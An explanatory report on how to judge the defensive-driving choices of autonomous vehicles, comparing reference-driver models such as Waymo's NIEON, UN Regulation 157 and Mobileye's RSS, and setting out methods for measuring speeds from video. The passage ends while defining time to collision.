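# Defensive-driving failures of autonomous vehicles and how to judge them from observed behaviour

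## What defensive driving is and how an automated vehicle makes its choices

Defensive driving means choosing speed, position and timing so that a crash stays avoidable even if other people make mistakes or something hidden appears. Instructors in the United States have taught it to human drivers since the middle of the twentieth century. Self-driving cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities and must make the same choices, such as how fast to pass a row of parked cars, how large a gap to accept before turning across traffic, and whether to wait behind a stopped bus. These choices are hard to judge from outside because crashes usually don't follow poor choices and occasionally follow good ones.

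*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) opens with the first death in a car crash in the United States. Four of the paper's seven main authors work at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On September 13, 1899, Henry Hale Bliss stepped down from a streetcar near Central Park in New York and was helping his companion out when a car hit him. He died the next day. A truck parked on the right had narrowed the lane, so the car was passing unusually close to the streetcar. The driver was charged with manslaughter and acquitted. The paper notes that New York had no traffic code until 1903, that no record shows the car going recklessly fast, and that the driver may have had no better response available once Bliss was in front of him. But he was entering a narrow gap beside a streetcar that passengers could step out of, in a place streetcar crews already knew as a "dangerous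 stretch", and one could argue that he should have slowed down before he got there.

### Where the idea comes from

Harold Smith opened a driving school in Detroit in 1948 and began teaching five driving habits. He renamed the business Smith System in 1952, and according to the company's own history, large companies later adopted the method for their fleet drivers. Smith System (2022) still teaches the same five habits. Their names are slogans, but instructor slides from Smith System (2003) give numbers for several of them, and most correspond at least partly to something an observer can see a vehicle do.

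| Habit | Instruction to a human driver | What to look for in an automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Aim high in steering | Look at least 15 seconds ahead (average drivers manage 3 to 6) | Early slowing or lane changes for a queue or closed lane that has long been in view |
| Get the big picture | Check mirrors every 5 to 8 seconds; stay at least 4 seconds behind the vehicle ahead; sit where you can see | A steady gap in front, and a longer one behind a truck that blocks the view |
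| Keep your eyes moving | Avoid fixing on one object for more than 2 seconds | A response to a cyclist at the side while something else is happening ahead |
| Leave yourself an out | Keep space all round; avoid clusters of traffic | Free room to one side; no lingering alongside another car |
| Make sure they see you | Make eye contact; signal or sound the horn in good time | Signals before movement; waiting until the other driver has visibly slowed |

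Fifteen seconds at 25 mph is about 170 metres, so the first habit requires a long stretch of road. The third habit applies least well to an automated vehicle, because its sensors cover many directions at once and it has no gaze for an observer to follow. The observer learns something only when the vehicle fails to respond.

The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, developed the country's first Defensive Driving Course in 1964. It has trained more than 80 million drivers, according to Vietas (2026) in *The Evolution of Roadway Safety*. The Council's *Instructor Admin Reference Guide* bases the course on two definitions. Defensive driving is driving in a way that saves lives, time and money, whatever the conditions and whatever other people do. A preventable collision is one "in which the driver failed to do everything reasonable to avoid it". The Council chose "reasonable" over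 "possible" because the possibilities are endless, but people can learn and measure reasonable actions.

Some employers apply this standard strictly. *Preventable vs. Non-Preventable Incidents* (Hanley, 2010) collects the policies of several large companies, including guidelines based on the Council's that the oil company Sunoco used. Under those guidelines, most intersection crashes are preventable even when the professional driver broke no traffic rule, because the driver should have approached prepared for someone else to break one. Merck went further and treated every collision as preventable to some degree. Merck's rule is useless as a test of a particular choice, since every driver who was ever in a crash would fail it, though it may be a sensible attitude to teach a sales force. A usable test has to specify which driver's conduct counts as reasonable and require only what is physically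 possible.

### Fault, reaction and the choice before

Defensive driving concerns only the choices a vehicle makes before a danger is visible. People who review an encounter like the Bliss crash tend to confuse whether the vehicle chose well at that stage with whether it was legally at fault and whether it reacted well once the danger was visible.

A driver can obey the law and still drive badly. The National Safety Council gives the example of someone doing a permitted 60 mph in poor visibility while most of the traffic is moving at 45. Similarly, a robotaxi might enter a junction on green at full speed, past a truck that hides the cross street, and be hit by someone running the red light. The robotaxi is not legally at fault, and it may have braked the instant the other car appeared, but a cautious driver would have eased off the accelerator beside the truck.

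Hard braking causes the most confusion here. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues warn that an insurer who raises premiums for every hard stop will discourage a manoeuvre that prevents collisions. They are right that the reaction is useful, but the same stop may also mean that the vehicle was going too fast for what it could see. A count of hard stops does not show whether it was.

All three questions matter because their answers lead to different remedies. Courts and insurers need to settle fault. A slow reaction suggests a problem in sensing or braking, while a poor earlier choice suggests a problem in the driving policy, the part of the system that decides whether to go, wait, slow, yield or change lane. A company may accurately report that its vehicle was not at fault and braked at once without saying anything about how the vehicle approached the hazard. The earlier choice is also the hardest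 of the three to score. Several of the driver models that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues review represent a person responding to a hazard that has already begun to develop, and there is much less agreement on what that person should have been doing ten seconds earlier.

### Who is driving

Responsibility for the choice depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and most public arguments concern Levels 2 and 4. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and must step in when needed. At Level 4, an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task, drives without supervision within set limits, such as a particular city or kind of weather. If the ADS cannot continue, it must bring the car to a safe stop itself.

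Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. A Tesla's level is harder to tell from a video clip, because the company offers both kinds of product. The "Full Self-Driving" feature in its customers' cars needs constant human supervision, but Tesla described its Austin ride service, which began in June 2025, as "fully autonomous" in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). With a Level 2 car, a bad turn may be the driver's choice or a choice by the software that the driver didn't overrule. If the driver brakes, observers can't tell what the software would have done.

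### One decision, step by step

Suppose a Level 4 robotaxi is travelling at 25 mph along a residential street. A delivery van has stopped in the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi would have to cross the centre line to pass it, and a car is approaching from the other direction.

An automated vehicle first senses its surroundings. Waymo's vehicles use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that combines data from all three over time into a set of objects. Here those would include the van, the oncoming car and perhaps a cyclist behind. The van also hides a strip of road and pavement. This hidden area, called an occlusion, matters as much to a defensive driver as anything in plain view.

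The software then predicts where each object is likely to go over the next few seconds. The oncoming car will probably hold its speed, though it might slow to let the robotaxi through. If a person is standing in front of the van, undetected by the sensors, the software has no past movement to extrapolate from. It either allows for the possibility that someone is there or treats that space as empty.

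The driving policy then compares the options of waiting, edging out for a better view, passing slowly and passing immediately. It weighs collision risk, traffic rules, progress and comfort, and repeats the comparison many times a second as the scene changes. Much of the behaviour an observer would call defensive or reckless comes from this step. In a simulation from *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), a car approaches the crest of a hill with a stationary vehicle hidden just beyond it. A planner that checked its path only against visible obstacles could not stop in time, while one that allowed for hidden vehicles slowed before the crest and stopped.

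Slowing down reduces progress, so companies do not simply maximize caution. In *OnCue* (2026), a set of simulated tests with hidden hazards, a conservative planner collided less than an occlusion-aware one in every class of hazard but made less progress in the tests with hidden vehicles. Some planners in these tests may have avoided a collision only because they had already gone past when the hidden road user arrived, so a low crash rate can reflect lucky timing rather than skill.

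These steps are less distinct in current vehicles than in this description. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" neural networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar at the scale on which it operates. However, a Waymo slide shows that its own design has moved some way in that direction, with a single model producing both the predictions about other road users and the driving actions. Waymo (2026) describes the design as "thinking fast and slow", with rapid sensor processing for immediate control and a slower vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, for unusual scenes. So when a robotaxi fails to slow beside the van, an observer usually cannot tell whether it missed the hidden strip,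 predicted that it was empty, or allowed for a pedestrian and rated the risk acceptable. Engineers with the vehicle's logs may be able to tell, but the steps can be hard for them to separate too when a model learns several together.

### Help from a distance

If the robotaxi cannot work out how to get round the van, it can ask remote assistance, a person elsewhere who gives information or advice but does not steer. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the vehicle sends a question, an agent answers within seconds, and the system may use or reject the answer. The vehicle keeps driving meanwhile and usually resolves the question before the agent replies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, too few to watch every car. Tesla gives its staff more control, allowing them to change the vehicle's path and, as a last resort, drive it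 directly. They may take over only at 2 mph or less and drive no faster than 10 mph.

Waymo says that remote assistance is not meant for avoiding collisions in real time. A car at 25 mph covers 11 metres every second, which leaves little time for remote staff to respond. But their advice can affect earlier choices, such as whether to go or wait. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report critical of the industry from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. The senator's staff also doubt that the vehicles reliably reject bad advice. They cite a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo vehicle passed a stopped school bus after relying on a remote agent's mistaken answer. One case cannot show how common such errors are, but it does show that what looks like the software's decision may depend partly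 on a person's judgement.

### Stopping distance

The choice of speed before a hazard appears matters so much because of a short formula:

distance = speed × response time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Stopping distance is the distance a car travels during the response time plus the distance it travels while braking. Response time is the time between the hazard becoming visible and the start of braking or steering. The National Safety Council allows 2.5 seconds for perception and reaction, a figure borrowed from highway design, and assumes dry-road friction of 0.70, which gives a deceleration of about 6.9 metres per second squared. At 25 mph (11.2 metres per second), the car travels 27.9 metres before its brakes come on and 9.1 metres while braking, for a total of 37 metres.

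Both assumptions are generous to the driver. The Council's table lists a braking distance of 171 feet from 60 mph, while Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite a 2021 average of 132 feet for passenger cars. An automated system may also respond faster than 2.5 seconds. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, made this point in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, saying that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car.

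A quick response helps, but speed matters more. Suppose the car brakes as hard as before and responds in only half a second. At 25 mph it needs 14.7 metres to stop, so if a pedestrian steps out from behind the van 12 metres ahead, the car will hit them at roughly 14 mph. At 20 mph it needs 10.3 metres and stops in time. To stop in 10.3 metres from 25 mph, it would have to respond in about a tenth of a second. In this example, the car avoids the collision by choosing a lower speed beforehand, which is a defensive choice and separate from reacting quickly.

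Outsiders try to recover these quantities from video, written reports and controlled tests. Video can show the vehicle's speed and the distances around it, but a bystander's camera has a different view from the vehicle's sensors, so it may not show when the hazard became visible to them. Crash reports and investigation files sometimes record that moment and any exchange with remote assistance, but much of the detail comes from the company whose vehicle was involved. On a test track, an engineer controls when a dummy pedestrian appears and can measure approach speed and response time separately, but only in situations the engineer thought of beforehand.

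## The human driver to compare it with

To judge from a vehicle's measured speed or response time whether it drove well, we have to compare that measurement with what another driver would have done. People who disagree about a crash are often comparing the vehicle with different drivers.

The table puts three human drivers in the robotaxi's position in the earlier delivery van example. Each has the same brakes as the robotaxi, and a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. The drivers' speeds and response times are illustrative.

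| Driver | Speed beside the van | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 25 mph | 0.5 seconds | Hits the pedestrian at about 14 mph |
| Distracted driver | 25 mph | 2.5 seconds | Hits the pedestrian at 25 mph, before braking |
| Attentive driver who only reacts | 25 mph | 1 second | Hits the pedestrian at about 24 mph |
| Careful driver who slowed for the van | 15 mph | 1 second | Stops with 2 metres to spare |

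A reference driver is a defined human driver, real or modelled, with whom an analyst compares the vehicle. A company could report that its vehicle outperformed an attentive human, a critic could reply that a careful human would have stopped, and both could be right because they chose different reference drivers. A driver with a one-second response would have stopped in time from 17 mph or less, so the argument here is about whether the van was a good enough reason to slow down by 8 mph.

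### The average driver

The average driver is the easiest standard to explain to the public, but it is a low one. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, the UK's Department for Transport points out that "average drivers" include people who are distracted, impaired or drunk, as well as skilled people who don't always take care.

The average is also hard to apply to a single encounter. An analyst cannot use a crash rate, which covers millions of miles, to work out how fast a human driver would have passed the van. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 Waymo study, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues warn against confusing average skill in an emergency with an average crash record. Someone who always responded with average skill would probably crash much less often than the average driver, because the average includes driving while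 drunk or looking at a phone.

Subtracting phone use from the statistics also does not show how a good driver would perform. Scanlon and colleagues cite 2019 research by Flannagan and others, which found that drivers who were not using a phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting.

### An attentive driver who only reacts

Waymo's reference driver is a computer model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents a sober driver who is looking in the right place every time something goes wrong, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no such person exists.

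The simulation starts NIEON at the Waymo vehicle's speed and position, and the two drive identically until a conflict begins. NIEON therefore slowed down from 25 mph beside the van only if the Waymo vehicle did.

The analysts then have to decide when to start timing the response. This is simple in a laboratory, where a light comes on and the subject presses a pedal. In real traffic there is often no clear moment to choose, according to *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023). For example, an oncoming driver about to turn left across the robotaxi's path may creep forward, hesitate and then go.

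To solve this, Engström and colleagues proposed in 2022 to treat the response as a change of belief caused by surprising evidence. For example, an attentive driver might at first expect an oncoming car to wait, and the surprising alternative is that it is turning. Timing starts at the "stimulus onset", when the first evidence against the expectation appears. The "stimulus end" is when the evidence for the alternative has built up. People mark both moments by hand, following set guidelines, and the time between them is the "ramp-up time".

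A statistical model fitted to real crashes and near-crashes converts the ramp-up time into a response time. A pedestrian who runs out from behind a van produces a short ramp-up and therefore a quick response, while a car that drifts gradually out of its lane produces a longer ramp-up and a slower response. Waymo has built a library of scenario types, each with its own expectation, alternative, onset and end. NIEON uses a single estimate of the response time for each encounter, although response times would vary among real attentive drivers.

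Once the response time has passed, NIEON brakes. Its deceleration rises at 30 m/s³ and reaches its maximum of 8.3 m/s² in a little under 0.3 seconds. From 25 mph, the car stops about 9 metres after the brakes come on. The analysts also simulate braking while swerving left or right, and discard any swerve that would leave the road or hit a kerb or sign. In a swerve at 25 mph, the model steers towards a point 4 metres to the side and about 13 metres ahead, with sideways acceleration limited to 6.4 m/s². The limits on braking and sideways acceleration come from what human drivers did in real emergencies.

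This is more realistic than giving every driver the same reaction time. Scanlon and colleagues argue that a fixed time is likely to be wrong in any situation that differs from the one where it was measured, because people respond faster to some hazards than to others.

### The Chandler simulations

Scanlon and colleagues used NIEON to study fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was running a commercial ride service. They identified all 107 fatal crashes in the city from 2008 to 2017 and obtained records for 92. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them, and its experts did not know who wanted the reconstructions or why. The researchers excluded crashes that involved heavy vehicles or vehicles towing something, or that happened on roads with limits above 45 mph or in places Waymo's map did not cover, which left 72.

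In each simulation, Waymo's software replaced one of the original drivers. In 52 simulations it replaced the "initiator", whose surprising action had started the conflict, and it avoided all 52 crashes by not doing what the original driver did. In the other 39 it replaced the "responder", who had to deal with someone else's action. In three of these, the responder's car was struck from behind and could have done nothing about it. The remaining 36 turned out as follows.

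| Outcome for the 36 responders | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided early, without urgent braking or steering | 20 | The same 20, by inheritance |
| Conflicts that needed an urgent response | 16 | 16 |
| Collisions avoided in those conflicts | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk in those conflicts | 93% | 84% |

All six of NIEON's collisions involved another road user turning left across its path, and in three of them NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before the impact. Waymo's software did better mainly because it responded earlier. It avoided only two more of the 16 collisions than NIEON did, which is a narrow margin, but it also reduced the injury risk further in each of NIEON's six. The larger weakness is that Waymo supplied the vehicle software, the simulator and the reference driver. The results also come from 2022 software in a Chrysler Pacifica minivan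 on fairly slow roads, so they are weak evidence of how a current Waymo vehicle responds.

Early choices prevented 20 of the 36 crashes, more than urgent reactions did. The comparison with NIEON doesn't show whether a good human driver would have chosen better or worse, because NIEON copied those choices.

In one of the left-turn crashes, NIEON, which represents a sober driver with perfect attention, had a slightly higher risk of serious injury than in the original fatal crash. The original driver had been travelling just below the speed limit. NIEON copied the speed of Waymo's software, which drove at the limit, so it could not slow to below the original impact speed in time.

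### "Careful and competent" in British law

Britain's standard covers how a vehicle approaches a hazard as well as how it reacts to one. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for British roads that are safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. The Act defines travelling "safely" only as travelling to "an acceptably safe standard", so much of the word's practical meaning has to come from the statement.

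"Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The Law Commissions, the government's law reform advisers, also considered two alternatives: a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and a vehicle that is safer overall than the average driver. All respondents to the Commissions wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

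On June 17, 2026, the Department for Transport published a draft statement that describes careful and competent driving through behaviours, because no clear definition had emerged from an earlier call for evidence. Under its ten principles, a vehicle should obey traffic law, behave predictably, adapt to road and weather conditions and take particular care around the people most at risk. Under the third principle, which is the closest to defensive driving, vehicles should "predict, detect, and respond to hazards proactively", including potential hazards.

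The department also says that one operator compares its vehicle with an ideal driver who is never distracted or tired, and that this driver may resemble a careful and competent one "under some definitions". The description fits NIEON, but NIEON has no anticipation of its own, so it could meet the department's third principle only if the vehicle under test had already met it.

None of this is binding yet. The Act received Royal Assent on May 20, 2024, and the consultation closed on September 9, 2026, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS. The section of the Act that requires the statement was not yet in force in August 2026, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before it takes effect. The government plans to have the secondary legislation ready by the second half of 2027, according to the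 Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

### Two careful drivers in one UN regulation

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has tried to express the same idea in equations. Its *UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on a motorway and may prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over. An annex offers two models of a competent and careful human driver. If the model driver could avoid a collision, the automated system should avoid it too. The models cover a car cutting in ahead, a car ahead moving aside to reveal a slower one, and a car ahead braking suddenly.

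In one model, when another car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision (the time left before impact at present speeds) is under 2 seconds, and then brakes hard, reaching 0.774 g in 0.6 seconds.

The other model represents a driver who anticipates danger. It calculates one gap at which the driver could stop comfortably if the car ahead braked hard, and a shorter gap at which the driver could stop only by braking at the maximum rate. When the actual gap is between these two, the driver brakes in proportion to the risk. The model assumes a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 metres per second squared and maximum braking of 6 metres per second squared.

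Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car doing 50 km/h cuts in 30 metres ahead. The time to collision is almost 11 seconds, so the threshold model does not react. The anticipating model reacts to any gap below about 37 metres, and at 30 metres it brakes gently, at about 2.2 metres per second squared. Both models are in the same annex and both represent a careful driver, but only the anticipating model brakes in this situation.

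Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with real drivers. They used 38 near-crashes from an American project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each case, another car cut in and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers removed the volunteer's braking from the reconstruction, kept the car at a constant speed and let each model control it from there.

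The threshold model generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The anticipating model generally braked much earlier, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. The sample favours the humans, because it consists of attentive people who had avoided a crash. Even so, a "competent and careful" driver shouldn't crash where ordinary volunteers did not. The regulation doesn't explain the values it uses for the threshold model, as Olleja and colleagues point out, although a Japanese industry document gives some of the background.

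These parameters come from the regulation as amended in 2022. The amendments raised the top speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). The Council of the EU listed the regulation among those up for further changes at the June 2026 meeting of UNECE's vehicle forum. At that meeting, the forum adopted a broader regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. It requires these systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). Before the vote, the British government expected it to come into force in early 2027.

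### A formal rule instead of a driver

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, avoid modelling a person at all. They work at Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, and their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into rules that a computer can check. The best known of these sets the minimum gap behind another car:

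d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

- d is the minimum safe gap, or zero if the formula gives a negative number.
- v is the speed of the following car, and u is the speed of the car ahead.
- ρ (rho) is the following car's response time.
- a is the most the following car might accelerate during that response time.
- b is the least braking the following car will then apply.
- B is the hardest braking to expect from the car ahead.

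The formula describes a bad case in which the car ahead brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect, just as the following car is speeding up. The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the car ahead covers while stopping.

In this example, both cars are doing 25 mph, or 11.18 metres per second. The anticipating model in Regulation 157 gives a response time of 0.75 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared for the following car and 7 for the car ahead. The example also assumes that the following car might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during the response time. The following car would then travel 8.38 metres at its initial speed before braking, plus 0.56 metres from accelerating, and need another 13.39 metres to stop. The car ahead would stop in 8.92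 metres, so the minimum gap is 13.4 metres.

If the gap falls below 13.4 metres, the situation counts as dangerous. The following car must respond within 0.75 seconds and keep braking at 6 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule will never hit the car ahead if that car does not reverse or brake harder than B.

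The proof is sound, but the result depends heavily on the parameters. If the following car brakes at a comfortable 4 metres per second squared instead of 6, the gap rises from 13.4 metres to 20.1. If instead the car ahead could stop instantly, the gap rises from 13.4 metres to 22.3. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this and want regulators to set the values. They also want to avoid rules so defensive that the car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. At 25 mph, 13.4 metres is a gap of 1.2 seconds. Smith System's instructors ask for at least 4 seconds, or about 45 metres, so a car could follow the RSS rule perfectly and still fail a defensive driving lesson.

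The safe gap also depends on road conditions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) contrasts an icy hill with flat, dry pavement. Nobody would want to use a car that kept the same worst-case gap on both. The paper also describes how changes in the surroundings can make a situation unsafe even though every vehicle has followed the rules.

RSS includes a rule that vehicles must be careful where visibility is limited, as it is beside the van. But somebody still has to decide how likely a person is to be hidden there and how fast that person might reasonably step out. A formula can then apply those judgements consistently.

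### The dispute over reaction and anticipation

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, is a persistent critic of reaction models. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) argues that a model that starts when the hazard appears cannot show whether the vehicle should already have been going slower.

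One of Koopman's examples is a collision on January 17, 2026, when a Zoox robotaxi hit the door of a parked car as the car's driver was opening it. Zoox said that the door opened suddenly and that contact was "unavoidable". That may be true once the door had started to move, but Koopman asks about the seconds before. If somebody had just parked in a busy shopping district, or was visibly sitting in the car, a careful driver might have slowed down or moved over within the lane. Koopman does not claim that the robotaxi failed to do so, because Zoox had not released the video.

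After a collision with a child in Santa Monica the same month, Waymo made the kind of comparison Koopman objects to. It said that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, while its vehicle had slowed to under 6 mph, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human*. Koopman told Axios that a careful driver would have adjusted to the school drop-off beforehand or taken another route. He also said that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

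A good argument for reaction models is that they are reproducible. Analysts who put the same reconstruction into the same model will get the same answer, whether they work for the company or for its critics. By contrast, "careful" has no agreed definition, as the Department for Transport found when it asked for one. Hindsight can also distort judgments about whether a driver was careful, because almost any speed looks too fast once a child has run into the road.

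This is a strong reason to use a reaction model to judge reactions, but not to use one to judge the approach. Scanlon and colleagues say plainly that NIEON evaluates only collision avoidance, and Koopman calls such models useful, so the two sides disagree less about the model than about what a company may claim with it. The claim that "an attentive driver would have hit the child harder" is about the last second or so, but most readers will probably apply it to the whole encounter.

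Reaction models also depend on more judgement than they appear to, because someone has to mark the moment of surprise and choose the model driver's starting speed. Olleja and colleagues showed that a precise, repeatable model can still perform worse than ordinary drivers.

### Putting a number on caution

Koopman's objection is much more useful if analysts can measure caution, and to some extent they can. A cautious driver visibly adjusts before any hazard appears, for example by slowing down, moving over or leaving a longer gap. The obvious method is to record what good drivers do at the same place.

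Suppose analysts record 60 drivers passing a row of double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time, on dry days, and leave out anyone who is speeding or holding a phone. If half of the remaining drivers pass at 14 mph or less and nine in ten pass at 18 mph or less, then a robotaxi that passes at 25 mph is less cautious than almost all of them, whether or not a child runs out. This comparison is consistent with the draft British principles, which call for human data from comparable locations and from drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

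The analysts must choose good drivers by something other than their speed at that spot, or the argument becomes circular. One option is to use the standard set by the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. According to the Department for Transport, RDW defines a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Drivers who meet that standard could drive the same route on several mornings without knowing which stretch the analysts are studying.

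Even good drivers may share a bad habit. If everyone passes the school at 25 mph, a robotaxi that does the same will seem acceptable by comparison. A check that does not depend on local custom is to calculate whether the car, at the speed in question, could stop before reaching the nearest place where a person could plausibly step out.

It is less clear whether a robotaxi may drive faster than a human because it reacts faster. Being able to stop in the same distance does not make the risk the same. A human who responds in one second needs 10 metres to stop from 15 mph, and a robotaxi that responds in half a second can stop in that distance from nearly 20 mph. If a child steps out only 5 metres ahead, neither can stop in time, and the human hits the child at 15 mph and the robotaxi at more than 18. The human speed therefore seems the better starting point where people may appear at very short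 range. A company that wants to go faster should have to show that the extra speed does not increase the expected harm.

This method works best where good drivers pass every day under similar conditions. It will be weak for rare combinations of events, and it cannot capture a driver's decision to avoid the street. Analysts must still use judgement to choose the drivers and match the conditions, but they can make those choices publicly, before they know how the encounter ended.

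### Choosing the standard before looking at the outcome

1. Write down whether the question is about legal fault, the reaction or the choice before the hazard appeared. NIEON can help with the reaction. It cannot settle the other two.
2. Name the reference driver and state their approach speed, response time and braking. If the reference driver copies the vehicle's own speed, say so in the same sentence as the result.
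3. Decide when the comparison starts. To judge the earlier choice, start when the warning signs came into view, such as the school, the parked cars or the person sitting behind the wheel.
4. Choose the human data and the cut-off for acceptable caution. An analyst might decide, for instance, that a vehicle faster than nine in ten good drivers at that place has failed.
5. Show the scene, stopped just before the hazard appears, to people who don't know what happened next. Ask them what speed and position they would choose, and record their answers.
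6. Only then look at the outcome. Repeat the comparison with at least one other reasonable reference driver, and if the verdict changes, report both results.

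## Measuring an encounter from video

In 2019, people argued online about a video of an empty Waymo minivan turning left in front of a car whose driver had pulled alongside to film it. In *Waymo unmanned vehicle has debatable encounter with erratic videographer*, the blogger brad (2019) thought a defensive driver would have let the other car go first. A commenter defending the van counted six seconds between its first movement and its turn, while brad counted "barely a couple" in the same clip.

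They could have settled that point by counting frames, once they agreed which frame showed the van starting to turn. Whether the van should have gone is harder to settle, but people can argue about it more usefully when they agree on the times and distances. News coverage rarely includes these. For example, The Auto Wire's *Passengers Panic as Waymo Robotaxi Attempts Eight-Lane Turn* describes shouting passengers and another driver slowing down, but gives no speed or distance.

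### The procedure

1. Find the earliest and longest copy. People who repost a clip often crop it, zoom in or slow it down. Ask the person who filmed it for the original file, and look for a second recording from another car or a doorbell.
2. Establish the place, date and vehicle, and whether automation was engaged. Signs, buildings and lane markings should match street-level photographs, and the weather and shadows should fit the claimed date and time. An empty driver's seat in a moving Waymo settles the last point. A Tesla with someone in the driver's seat is much harder. Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2025), in *SAVeD*, assembled 2,119 social media clips of cars with driver assistance, and inferred its status from the driver's hands and gaze, the captions, and the car's model and year. They left out clips where the status was unclear. A caption is still only the uploader's word.
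3. Note the signals and the right of way. Write down what each driver's light showed at each moment, or that the camera didn't capture it.
4. Fix a scale from objects of known size on the road.
5. Count the frames between events, and write down the frame numbers so that someone else can check them.
6. Compute the speeds and gaps, each with a lowest and a highest plausible value.
7. Only then judge the choice, against a reference driver chosen beforehand.

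### Turning pictures into speeds

Broken lane lines on American roads usually have a 10-foot line followed by a 30-foot gap, so each line starts 40 feet after the previous one. Local markings vary, and it is worth checking them on site or on an aerial photograph. The analyst notes the frame in which a car's front tyre reaches the start of one line and the frame in which it reaches the start of the next. Then:

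speed = distance × frame rate / number of frames

This works even if the camera is moving, because the lines stay fixed to the road. The analyst should follow the point where the tyre touches the road, because the bonnet and roof are higher up and can appear over a stretch of road that the car may not have reached.

If there are no convenient lines, software can use the four corners of a rectangle of known size on the road to convert the picture into a view from above. Iuliani, Sawyer and colleagues (2025), in *ForeSpeed*, describe this method and give a simple rule for the error:

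relative speed error = distance error / distance + 2 × timing error / elapsed time

The timing error counts twice because the analyst has to time both the start and the end. Both fractions shrink as the measured path gets longer, so speeds estimated from short clips can be very uncertain. In an exercise set by the Netherlands Forensic Institute, a car travelling at 81 km/h was visible for only five frames on each measured stretch of road. The first two frames of one stretch gave an estimate of 82 ± 26 km/h, and all five gave about 82.5 ± 8.5 km/h. The two-frame estimate happened to be close to the true speed, but an analyst working on a real case could not have known that.

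Iuliani and colleagues then tested the method on a pickup truck driven past several security cameras at about 30 mph. They checked its true speed with the speedometer and GPS. About 85% of the estimates were within 2 mph of the true speed, whether the truck crossed the picture or drove towards or away from the camera. The calculated error range was usually a few mph when the truck crossed the picture, but exceeded 12 mph in some clips where it drove towards or away from the camera. A passenger filming oncoming traffic has this same view along the road.

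These results are encouraging, but Amped Software makes the tool and its own staff tested it. The truck drove in a straight line at a nearly constant speed, and the testers excluded clips in which they could not see the tyres meet the road. A bystander's clip of a turning robotaxi will often be harder to measure from.

### Three measures of a close encounter

Crashes are rare at any one junction, so traffic engineers also study conflicts. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes a conflict as a scenario in which two road users will probably collide without evasive action. *Surrogate Safety Measures from Traffic Simulation Models*, an FHWA-sponsored study, recommends several measures of a conflict's severity, including the following three. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, traces one of these, time to collision, to a 1972 paper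 and another, post-encroachment time, to a 1984 paper.

**Time to collision** is the time left before impact if both road users keep their present speed and path. For one car approaching another from behind:

time to collision = gap / (speed of the car behind − speed of the car ahead)

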